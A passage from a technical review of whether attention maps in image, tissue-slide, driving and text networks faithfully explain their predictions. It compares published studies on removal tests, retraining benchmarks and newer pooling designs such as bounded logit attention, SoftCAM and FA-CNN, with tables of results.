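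Training with hard attention calculates a separate loss for each segment and weights these losses by the attention. If any weight falls on the background, the classifier has to predict labels from irrelevant segments, so the loss stays above zero and training can still improve the focus. Training starts slowly, however, because the classifier initially trains mostly on background. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore tried starting with soft attention and switching to hard attention later. They also tested classifying every segment separately and averaging the probabilities, which takes much more computation when there are many segments.

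They counted a mosaic as well handled only if both the foreground's weight and the probability of the correct class were above 0.8. On CIFAR-10 mosaics, the percentages were:

| Training | 5 segments: accuracy | 5 segments: well handled | 20 segments: accuracy | 20 segments: well handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 75.3 | 37.1 | 65.2 | 23.8 |
| Hard attention | 63.3 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 1.9 |
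| Soft, then hard | 76.6 | 59.0 | 66.0 | 38.2 |
| Averaged probabilities | 77.9 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 47.2 |

This standard is stricter than FT, since a foreground weight of 0.6 fails even though it must be the highest weight. Still, switching from soft to hard attention improved focus far more than accuracy. On CIFAR-100 mosaics with 20 segments, the switch barely changed either.

### Attention in image captions

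Pandey and colleagues also present evidence that attention often falls on the right place. They used the captioning network of Xu and colleagues and the COCO dataset, in which people have drawn boxes around objects from 80 categories. The network never received these boxes in training. Whenever it produced a word for one of the objects, such as "puppy" for a dog, the researchers compared the enlarged attention map with a map that was 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside. The average cosine between the two was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for random maps with 20 of the 196 cells switched on.

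This comparison favours the attention maps, because the cosine is lower for maps that cover few cells. A flat map's cosine equals the square root of the box's share of the image, so it scores 0.5 when the box covers a quarter of the image. By the same arithmetic, the random maps' score of 0.24 implies that flat maps would have averaged about 0.75 if each weight filled one square cell, or less if the enlargement blended neighbouring cells. A score of 0.54 is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

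A fairer comparison uses only the 20 highest cells of each attention map, all set to 1. Their cosine was 0.43, compared with 0.24 for the same number of random cells. The attention maps therefore favour the object, but some of the advantage may come from objects being near the centre of the image. This experiment had no centre-weighted baseline, unlike the comparison with human attention by Das and colleagues.

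### Different training runs, different maps

Neural networks start training from random weights, so two runs of the same design can produce different attention maps. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) measured how much this matters using sets of 250 items. The items were random vectors of four numbers, handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells. Depending on the task, a set was positive if it contained at least one item of a given type, items of two given types, or items of exactly one of two given types.

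For each task they chose the five network configurations with the best validation accuracy, as a researcher without item labels would, and trained each one 100 times. They judged the attention weights by the probability that a randomly chosen important item had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random weights would score 0.5, and the researchers considered a map poor if it scored 0.65 or less. They then averaged the attention weights of 20 networks to see whether this made poor maps less common:

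| Items | Rule | Mean score | Poor maps, one network | Poor maps, 20 runs of one configuration | Poor maps, 20 networks of several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | At least one | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Vectors | Both | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Vectors | Exactly one | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | At least one | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Both | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
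| Digits | Exactly one | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | At least one | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Both | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Exactly one | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention was misleading in roughly one run out of ten or fewer on most tasks, but in about half of the runs or more on two of the vector tasks. Accuracy did not reliably reveal these failures. On the simplest vector task, every network from the chosen configurations had a validation accuracy of 100 percent, yet map scores differed by as much as 0.74 within one configuration. Even ideal weights could score only about 0.92 on this task because the two types of vector overlap. At least one of these networks must therefore have scored below 0.2, so it usually gave the unimportant items more weight. Accuracy and map quality were clearly correlated only on the two harder vector tasks.

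The design of the sets probably contributed to these failures. In the simplest tasks, about half of the items in a positive set were important. When the items are vectors, this moves their plain average from 0 to about 0.5 in each of the four entries, with a random error of only about 0.07. A network can easily detect this shift without attention, much like the classifier that succeeds before its focus network has learned. But Haab and colleagues report that changing the proportion of important items had little effect on their results, except in extreme cases.

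Averaging the attention weights of several networks removed most of the poor maps, especially when the networks had different configurations. The averaged maps are useful for finding important cells in a tissue sample, but less useful for explaining a particular network, because the average can look sensible even if that network's attention was in the wrong place.

An attention map can also change within a single training run. *ASMIL* (2026), a study of tissue slides, reports that the attention over the same slide kept oscillating from one pass through the training data to the next. The published map then depends partly on when the researchers stopped training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) has a sensible way to compare explanations between runs. It considers only pairs of networks that give the same answer, and measures how many of the most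 relevant input features their explanations share.

### From mosaics to real images

Pandey and colleagues call their own task "cartoon-like". It provides a counterexample, which is enough to prove that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct focus. But an FT of 80 percent on mosaics can't be used to estimate how often attention maps of photographs are wrong.

Photographs differ from mosaics in ways that could ease or worsen the problem. The filters before a convolutional attention module are trainable, so they can learn features that let a linear score separate objects from background, which should make compensating errors less common. Early success seems more likely to carry over, since plain average pooling already works well on photographs. SimPool's small accuracy gains on ImageNet suggest that locating the object precisely did little to reduce the loss. Overlapping receptive fields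 also make it harder to define a wrong place. And real backgrounds, such as the sky behind an airplane, are often informative, whereas a background segment in a mosaic never contains evidence about the label.

Tissue slides come closer to the artificial task, because a small tumour can determine the label of a whole slide and pathologists can outline it. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) tested several networks on lymph node slides from the CAMELYON16 dataset. Ordinary attention pooling had an AUC of 98.7 out of 100 for detecting cancer, and its weights identified the tumour patches with an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.2. TransMIL, a transformer-based network, detected cancer even better, with an AUC of 99.9, but its attention map scored only 28.2 on the same measure of patch identification. TransMIL exchanges information between patches before it classifies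 the slide, so the attention at a patch no longer reflects that patch alone.

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* modified patches of pathology slides to test attention networks that detect metastatic breast cancer. The attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction, and the networks could overlook small tumours.

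In another of the digit tasks by Hense and colleagues, the network had to report whether a set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. Attention MIL had an AUC of 1.00, but its weights scored only 0.53 at identifying the digits that supported or opposed the answer, compared with 0.31 for random numbers and 0.91 for xMIL-LRP. When Chraki and colleagues scored the supporting digits separately, ordinary attention reached 86.8 out of 100, compared with 53.1 when they included opposing digits. So attention mostly found the supporting digits, but a low weight did not identify the opposing ones.

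Other researchers have built images that look more like photographs but still have a known relevant region. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They argue that real photographs have no general ground truth for explanations, since the correct map depends on what the network has learned. Because their networks were about 99 percent accurate, they infer that the networks used the shapes. That is reasonable if the backgrounds are unrelated to the classes. But a network might need only a corner to tell a square from a circle, so the correct map may not cover the whole shape.

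*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds misleading cues of known strength to images of clothing on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, and provides an exact mask of each item. The cue is a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matches the class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of cases. One test set keeps this link and another breaks it, so a drop in accuracy from the first to the second shows that a network relied on the cue. An attention map might reveal reliance on the coloured patch, but it couldn't single out the tint, because the tint is present at every location.

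## What happens to the output when attended regions are removed?

To test what a network's decision depends on, researchers have intervened on attention in three ways, which answer different questions.

### Three ways to intervene

Setting a location's attention weight to zero removes its local feature from the weighted sum without changing the features themselves. This tests how much the classifier depends on what it receives from that location. Replacing the whole map with other weights tests whether the output depends on that particular map. Masking pixels and running the network again tests whether the network depends on the masked content, including any information that reaches the classifier through neighbouring local features or through g.

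The four-location example shows how far the results can differ. The two classes have the weight vectors (0.25, 4) and (1, 0), and the network chooses the second class. For the last row, suppose that masking the pixels at location 1 changes the feature there to (0, 0) and leaves g unchanged. Suppose it also weakens the feature at location 2 from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), because receptive fields overlap.

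| Intervention | Attention weights | Logits | Probability of second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 1.08, 1.25 | 54% |
| Zero location 1 | 0, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.77, 0.03 | 32% |
| Zero location 1 and rescale | 0, 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 1.99, 0.08 | 13% |
| Swap the weights of locations 1 and 2 | 0.22, 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 | 2.43, 0.48 | 12% |
| Choose a map with the same margin | 0, 0, 0.09, 0.91 | −0.14, 0.04 | 54% |
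| Mask the pixels at location 1 | 0.22, 0.35, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.39, 0.09 | 43% |

Every method of removing location 1 changes the output, but the size of the change depends on the method. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one again. Without this step, the pooled vector shrinks towards zero, giving the classifier an input unlike those it was trained on.

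Swapping two of the attention map's weights reverses the decision, but a replacement map with 91 percent of its weight on the empty location 4 leaves both probabilities unchanged. A researcher who tried only one of these replacements could conclude that the map matters or that it doesn't, depending on which one they tried.

### Masking what a steering network attends to

Kim and Canny tested their steering network by masking pixels. They used about 16 hours of driving video from three collections, mostly of highways in clear daytime weather. A five-layer convolutional network processes each frame. A recurrent layer carries information from one frame to the next and helps set the softmax weights and predict the steering.

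To divide an attention map into regions, the method enlarged and blurred the map, then scattered 500 random points over it, with more points where attention was higher. A clustering algorithm grouped densely packed points into blobs, across time as well as space, and discarded isolated points. The method then drew a convex outline around each blob, set all the pixels inside to zero, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. The displayed map kept only the blobs whose removal made the prediction worse.

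In recordings from the company Comma.ai, 62 percent of the blobs had no effect on the output when removed and counted as spurious, compared with 58 percent in recordings from a Hyundai research centre. Kim and Canny give no figure for the third collection.

They think attention has to find everything that might matter and pass it to the later layers for the final decision, so they don't conclude that it failed. For example, their network attends to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, much as a person notices something at the edge of vision before looking at it directly. Kim and Bansal (2020) report in *Attentional Bottleneck* that plain softmax attention also tended to mark all potentially important areas in a driving network that works from a top-down drawing of the road. Their finding is consistent with this explanation, but it comes from looking at the attention maps,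 not from removing regions.

The explanation is plausible, but a blob could also fail the test for other reasons. If the lane markings on either side of the road each suffice for steering, masking one at a time changes nothing, and both count as spurious even though masking them together would leave the network without guidance. This network also joins its weighted features instead of summing them, so its later layers can largely ignore a bright location. The 62 percent therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for networks like those of Jetley and colleagues.

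It is also not entirely clear what the percentages count, because Kim and Canny describe the test in two ways. In the introduction, they describe setting the attention weights of each blob to zero, but in the method section they describe setting its pixels to zero. Zeroing the weights could leave information from the blob in neighbouring features, whereas zeroing the pixels also makes the network compute new features and weights outside the blob. The method section is more detailed and is probably the better guide.

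They also do not state how small a change counts as no effect. They describe measuring a decrease in performance, so a blob that pulled the steering in the wrong direction might have been classed as spurious despite its influence. The percentages are based on the number of blobs, so if the blobs without effect were mostly faint, they could account for much less than 62 percent of the total attention weight.

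### The dispute over language models

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) started a dispute over networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or compare sentences. Jain and Wallace expected a faithful attention map to agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a very different map to lead to a different answer.

The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent encoder, where each word's vector can include information from the whole text, the average τ between attention and gradient rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

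For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. They also searched for the attention map that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Such alternatives were common. One exception was a set of medical records, where changing the attention for patients identified as diabetic did change the output, probably because a few words were strong indicators of the disease.

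Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second for two reasons. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from it and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the original false.

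They proposed their own tests, the first of which checked whether attention was necessary at all. When they retrained the networks with equal attention weights, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped the news articles from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

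They also measured how much maps differ between ordinary training runs, since an alternative map is less impressive if a new random start changes the map just as much. For patients without diabetes, the maps varied a great deal from the random start alone. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that attention in convolutional text classifiers can also be extremely unstable on some datasets.

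Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give the same answers as the original networks but with different attention. On all four remaining datasets, the new networks classified about as well as the originals, and their maps differed from the original maps by an average of 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's central observation therefore holds despite the objection, though their separate search for each text had exaggerated how easily the maps can change.

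The alternative maps were usually less useful, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed maps to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial network. On records of anaemia, the original and adversarial weights did equally well. So the original attention had usually learned something about which words are informative, even where the network could have reached its answer without that map. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that similar adversarial training failed to produce different maps for question answering and sentence comparison.

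### What carries over to attention pooling in images

The poor agreement between attention weights and gradients comes from the encoder. If the attention weights stay fixed, as they did in Jain and Wallace's calculation, the gradient of a logit with respect to local feature l_i is a_i w_t. Its length is proportional to the attention weight a_i, so at the pooling layer, ranking features by gradient length gives the same order as ranking them by attention weight. The rankings can differ at the input because the encoder makes each feature depend on many words or pixels.

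Removing attended regions may change a convolutional image network's output less when its receptive fields are wide. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern in text classifiers by removing items, from most to least attended, until the decision changed. Classifiers with recurrent encoders often kept their answer until most of the items were gone. Those with convolutional encoders, whose features covered only two neighbouring words on each side, changed their answers much sooner. Classifiers without an encoder changed theirs sooner still, and their attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. A late layer of an image network is probably closer to the recurrent case, because its features depend on most of the image.

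How freely the map can change depends on the numbers of locations and classes. For a linear classifier with K classes, a replacement map leaves all the probabilities unchanged if it preserves K − 1 differences between logits. The weights must also sum to one, which makes K conditions on n weights. That leaves at least n − K independent directions in which the map can move:

| Case | Locations or words | Classes | Free directions |
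|---|---|---|---|
| Film review of average length | 179 | 2 | at least 177 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-by-8 grid | 64 | 10 | at least 54 |
| CIFAR-100, 8-by-8 grid | 64 | 100 | usually none |
| CIFAR-100, 32-by-32 grid | 1,024 | 100 | at least 924 |
| Tissue slide | 10,000 | 2 | at least 9,998 |

These counts are for exactly equal probabilities. If the probabilities only need to be close, a confident classifier allows more variation in the attention weights, because large changes in its logits barely affect a probability near 1. Jain and Wallace's result should still carry over easily to tissue slides and fine grids, and less easily to a coarse grid with many classes.

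Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to searching for an alternative map separately for each input also applies here. In the parametrised module, one vector u sets the weights for every image, so the module usually couldn't produce an arbitrary map for one photograph without also changing its maps for others. Even if another map gives the same output, the original weights are still the exact proportions in which the local features entered g_a. The alternative map disproves only the stronger claim that the output required those proportions.

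Their test with equal weights is easy to adapt by retraining the same network with every a_i fixed at 1/n. SimPool's comparison with average pooling is close to this test, and its small gains on ImageNet suggest that those networks hardly needed attention to classify well.

### Support or suppression?

A highly weighted region can affect the answer by working against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this by removing the region x* with the largest explanation weight and measuring the change in the probability of the predicted class:

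ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*)

If the explanation gives region x* a positive weight but ΔC is negative, the network became more confident when x* was removed, and the explanation fails for that input. Attention weights are never negative, so explanations based on them fail whenever the most attended region suppresses the prediction.

In the four-location example, removing location 1 and rescaling the other weights lowers the probability of the predicted second class from 54 to 13 percent, so the map passes the removal test. If a bias of 0.5 is added to the first class, the network instead predicts that class with a probability of 58 percent, and removing location 1 raises this to 92 percent. The map then fails, although its weights and the local features have not changed.

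Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a neutral value. The table gives the percentage of failures on two text datasets and on VQA 2.0, which contains questions about photographs:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention times gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
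| Attention times size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention times sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |

For a linear classifier after attention pooling, the gradient of a logit with respect to the attention weight a_i is the evidence v_i, so attention times gradient is the contribution a_i v_i. The improvement from 40 to 6 percent therefore strongly supports showing contributions instead of attention weights, although the tested networks were more complicated than this linear case. Of the four networks that answered questions about images, only one used a plain grid of convolutional features, from a ResNet-101. The other three used regions that an object detector had already picked out, and two of those three were transformers.

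The test counts any increase in confidence, however small, as a failure. If removing the top region has almost no effect, the sign of ΔC is nearly random, so some of the 40 percent may be regions that barely mattered rather than regions that suppressed the answer. In both cases, the brightest region was not the reason for the answer.

Liu and colleagues also found that four existing measures of faithfulness hardly distinguished explanations that failed from those that passed. Those measures cover many regions at once, which can hide a wrong sign on the most important one. In text classifiers, explanations failed more often as the researchers added nonlinear layers.

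### Removing patches and objects

Removing regions has fewer side effects with tissue slides. Ordinary attention-based multiple instance learning (MIL) encodes each patch separately, so deleting a patch has the same effect as setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others. Deletion leaves no blank area, and the network has been trained on slides with different numbers of patches.

Chraki and colleagues removed patches from correctly classified slides in order of importance. If a ranking is good, confidence should fall steadily. It did not with ordinary attention MIL, which is what the removal formula predicts when some highly weighted patches have less evidence for the class than average. Confidence did fall smoothly for CIA-MIL, which compares learned attention with random attention during training, and for the researchers' own network, which trains a second, counterfactual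 attention map alongside the usual one. The comparison isn't quite even, because they ranked patches for their own network by the difference between its two maps. That difference can separate supporting from opposing patches, whereas ordinary attention has no sign.

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) removed whole objects from more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. Their model, PlanT 2.0, is a transformer that plans from a list of nearby objects, so its attention differs from a convolutional heat map. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified it in 98.3 percent of cases, mostly because attention was concentrated on the vehicle directly ahead. With two relevant objects,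 it identified fewer than half of them. Even at a strict threshold, when attention identified a single object on those single-lane roads, that object was relevant only 27.9 percent of the time.

### Masked images and retraining

Masking pixels has the same weakness as the occlusion test. If accuracy falls, the reason may be the missing information or the strange appearance of the image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this is by replacing a random 90 percent of each ImageNet photograph's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network couldn't use it in that form.

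Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), compares heat maps by masking the pixels that each map ranks highest in all the training and test images. It then trains new networks from scratch on the masked images and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the map was better at finding informative pixels. To limit the effect of chance, they trained five networks for every setting. Several widely used gradient methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

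Retraining, however, produces a network with the same design but different weights, which can learn to use information that the original ignored. For example, if a network recognises a bird only by its beak, an accurate map highlights the beak. After the beak is masked, the new network may reach the same accuracy by using the feathers, so the accurate map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone, and they mask several percentages of pixels to look for a sudden drop. This helps to find redundant information in the dataset, but it doesn't show which part of that information the original network used.

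ROAR can also favour maps for their shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heat maps after the network had produced them. They prove that this can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps mask connected areas, whereas a new network can fill in scattered missing pixels from those around them. On the CUB bird photographs, retrained networks were 71.0 percent accurate with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28.2 percent accurate with a single random rectangle of the same area removed.

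Attention maps have an advantage in this comparison because enlarging a coarse grid produces connected areas. Outperforming randomly scattered pixels is therefore weak evidence that an attention map highlights the right places. A fairer baseline would move the same highlighted shapes to random places in the image, so that the map could score better only because of where the shapes are.

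## Can modules be designed to give more faithful maps?

An ordinary attention map does not show how the classifier uses each local feature, and a softmax leaves some weight on every location. Newer designs change the module or its training loss to address these problems. Most lose little accuracy in published tests, but several score well mainly on the quantity they were trained to optimise.

### Selecting local features outright

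Bounded logit attention (BLA), from Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Bounded logit attention*, replaces graded weights with a yes-or-no selection. It scores each location against a learned vector u and caps the score at zero:

c_i = min(0, u · l_i)

During training, the module multiplies these scores by 0.1 and applies a softmax to turn them into ordinary weights. After training, it keeps only the locations whose capped score is exactly zero and passes their unweighted average to the classifier. Several locations can tie for the highest score because of the cap, so the number selected can vary from image to image.

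Suppose the uncapped scores are 3, 1, −2 and −20. The cap turns them into 0, 0, −2 and −20, which give weights of 0.34, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.05 during training. After training, the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The third location supplies 28 percent of the descriptor during training and none of it afterwards. The two sets of weights agree only if the module learns strongly negative scores for the locations it rejects. One variant reduces this mismatch by ignoring, during training, locations whose weight is below a threshold of roughly an equal share.

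Baumhauer and colleagues also tried adding a global descriptor g, as in Jetley and colleagues' parametrised score. The module then learned scores of around −1,000 and selected a single location. They suspect that g let the module "cheat" by becoming very certain. A simpler explanation may be that g let the module avoid the cap. Adding u · g shifts all the scores equally. This shift cancels out in an ordinary softmax, but not when the scores are capped. If the shift is large and negative, every score falls below the cap, and the module becomes ordinary softmax attention again.

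They tested BLA on an EfficientNet-B0 with frozen convolutional layers and a 7-by-7 grid. For comparison, they adapted an older method, learning to explain (L2X), to select a fixed number of local features. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs:

| Dataset | Plain average | Fixed-size selection | BLA | BLA with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.12 | 97.67 | 99.02 | 99.05 |
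| 120 dog breeds | 83.57 | 77.30 | 82.34 | 82.69 |
| 200 bird species | 67.94 | 64.51 | 67.22 | 68.01 |

Accuracy hardly fell, but the cross-entropy loss rose a lot. For dog breeds, the loss went from 0.53 with plain averaging to 0.84 with BLA and 1.13 with the threshold. The networks' predicted probabilities therefore fit the correct breeds less well, which matters to anyone who uses those probabilities as a measure of confidence.

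The researchers compared BLA and CAM maps with scores from LIME, which covers random combinations of image patches and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. BLA's rank correlation with LIME was lower than CAM's on cats and dogs (0.37 versus 0.47) but higher on dog breeds (0.47 versus 0.33) and birds (0.37 versus 0.08). The researchers computed the LIME scores on the original network without BLA, so the comparison tests whether a BLA map could explain that network. It also shares the weaknesses of other masking tests.

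In a study of the maps' plausibility, 62 volunteers judged the BLA map more reasonable than the CAM map in 71 percent of comparisons and less reasonable in 14 percent. They also preferred it to a BLA map from another image, by 79 to 6 percent.

Baumhauer and colleagues call the selection faithful by construction, which is true in the narrow sense that an unselected local feature doesn't contribute directly to any logit. But each selected feature can depend on the whole image, because EfficientNet-B0 contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks. The selection also doesn't show which of the selected features count against the predicted class.

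### When the selection itself gives away the answer

A selector trained together with its classifier can encode the class in its choice of region. Suppose the selector receives a whole photograph and the classifier receives only one patch, with the rest blank. The selector could learn to choose the top left corner for every cat and the top right corner for every dog. The classifier could then label every photograph correctly from the patch's position alone, and the map would highlight background instead of the animal.

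Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues raised this objection to L2X in 2021. As Baumhauer and colleagues describe it, L2X explanations can lose fidelity when a single patch encodes the prediction, and the variant REAL-X forces the selector to learn masks without such a code. In Baumhauer and colleagues' own test on cats and dogs, the original L2X, which selects image patches, was 96 percent accurate with soft weights but 50 percent accurate, no better than chance, with the eight selected patches alone. The patches also looked meaningless. Something other than their visible content must have produced the 96 percent. A hidden code is one possibility, but soft weights also let through traces of the rest of the image.

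Averaging the selected features discards their positions, which rules out the corner trick but not every code. In the earlier mosaic example with classes A, B and C, the focus score ranked class C's foreground segment below the background. If the module selects only the top-scoring segment, it picks the foreground for A and B but a background segment for C. The classifier learns to predict C from background and makes no mistakes, even though the selected segment contains nothing about C.

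A second classifier can expose this code if it trains on randomly chosen segments. It sees background segments equally often with all three labels, so it can't associate them with C. Given the selector's choices, it would still recognise A and B but do no better than chance on C. If the second classifier is much less accurate than the original, the choice of segments may therefore convey information that the segments themselves don't contain. Baumhauer and colleagues don't report such a check for BLA. Their frozen convolutional layers make a code harder to learn, because the features can't adapt to carry it, but the code in the mosaic example doesn't need adaptable features.

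### Making class evidence part of the prediction

*LAP* (2022) proposes Local Attention Pooling, an attention-based pooling layer meant to build explanations into a convolutional network and improve its performance. The layer also lets users add human knowledge during training through weak supervision. On three datasets, including ImageNet, its maps were reportedly more faithful than those of common methods that explain a network from its internal values. However, if training includes human knowledge about where to look, a map's agreement with human judgments is no longer independent support for it. The same is true of the human-trained module of Linsley and colleagues.

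*Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) uses no attention weights. It computes a grid of evidence for each class, averages each grid, and applies a softmax to the averages. For a ResNet, which already ends in average pooling and one linear layer, this is the CAM formula described earlier. Converting VGG matters more because its classifier has several nonlinear layers. Soft-CAM applies those layers at each location separately and then averages the results, much as additive MIL does with patches, so the average of each class's map is exactly its logit.

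The other new element is a penalty on the evidence map during training. Penalising the absolute values (lasso) pushes most of the evidence to zero and gives a sparse map. Penalising larger values more heavily (ridge) keeps the evidence small but spread out. Unlike a post-hoc method, the penalty changes what the network learns.

Djoumessi and Berens tested SoftCAM on photographs of the retina, OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) and chest X-rays. The lasso version of ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 89.5, 99.6 and 94.1 percent on the three datasets, compared with 89.9, 99.4 and 95.3 percent for the ordinary network. For VGG-16, the lasso version and the original differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

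The next table compares the ResNet maps. Precision is the share of the 15 highest-ranked patches that overlap with findings marked by doctors. The deletion score measures how much of the model's confidence remains as the highest-ranked patches are removed, so lower is better.

| Images | Measure | Grad-CAM | SoftCAM | SoftCAM with lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | Precision | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
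| Retina photographs | Deletion | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| OCT scans | Precision | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| OCT scans | Deletion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | Precision | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays | Deletion | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The penalty appears to matter much more than building the map into the network. The penalty made a large difference on OCT scans, improving both measures, although the doctors had marked only 40 of these images. On retina photographs, it improved precision but left the deletion score slightly worse than Grad-CAM's. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, had the best deletion score there (0.69).

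Without the penalty, SoftCAM on a ResNet should match Grad-CAM except for a constant factor, the bias and the missing negative values. The gap in precision on OCT scans (0.15 versus 0.46) must therefore come from those details or from differences between two separately trained networks, not from SoftCAM being "inherently interpretable".

Training did not optimise precision or the deletion score directly, which makes the lasso results more convincing. But Djoumessi and Berens ran each map's deletion test on the network that produced it, so a lower score can mean either that the map is better or that the network depends on fewer regions. A network that depends on fewer regions is easier to explain, but this doesn't show that its map describes it more accurately. SoftCAM also leaves the receptive field and the coarse grid unchanged, with 16 by 16 cells for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

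### Assigning channels to classes

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) presents Feature-Align CNN (FA-CNN), which also has no attention module. It builds class evidence into the channels by permanently assigning each channel of the last convolutional layer to one class. With 600 channels and 100 classes, each class gets six. A class's score is the average of its six channels over all locations, and the network divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get the class's share.

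There are no learned weights between the last feature maps and the class scores, so averaging a class's channels at each location gives that class's evidence map. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this map is identical to Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two match because the gradient of a class score is the same positive constant for all of that class's channels and zero for all others.

They also limit how fast the features can change from layer to layer. With F as the convolutional part of layer L and X_L as its output, the rule is

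X_L = max(0, (1 − 1/L) X_{L−1} + (1/L) tanh(F(X_{L−1})))

At layer 10, for instance, each value keeps 90 percent of its previous size and can gain or lose at most 0.1. A channel assigned to "stork" therefore can't take on an unrelated meaning in the next layer. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps for that class also highlighted the grass. By layer 12, they were concentrated on the bird and largely matched the Grad-CAM map.

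Accuracy depended on how the researchers trained the networks for comparison:

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | Simple | 93.1% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Simple | 93.6% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

FA-CNN did better than a ResNet with the same simple training on the two harder datasets, but 0.3 to 1.8 points worse than a ResNet with standard training. Farvardin and Chapman don't report results for FA-CNN with standard training, so it is unclear how much the design itself reduces performance.

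The FA-CNN paper tests its maps by removing pixels and measuring accuracy. It describes removing the most important pixels first but treats high remaining accuracy as a success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels are removed first. FA-CNN and Grad-CAM did worse than two methods based on covering parts of the image with up to 20 percent of the pixels removed, and about as well at 40 to 60 percent. Maps from layer 18 did worse than maps from the last layer, so the gradual changes between layers are easy to see but harder to use as explanations.

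FA-CNN's evidence can never be negative. An object can still reduce one class's share by adding to another class's score, but a reader would have to compare several maps to notice. Farvardin and Chapman list the lack of negative evidence as a limitation and suggest that it may explain why the covering methods did better.

### Training attention with a counterfactual

CAR-MIL, Chraki and colleagues' network for tissue slides, learns two sets of attention weights over the same patches. The factual weights produce the prediction. The counterfactual weights are meant to differ only slightly from the factual ones but lead the same classifier to a different answer.

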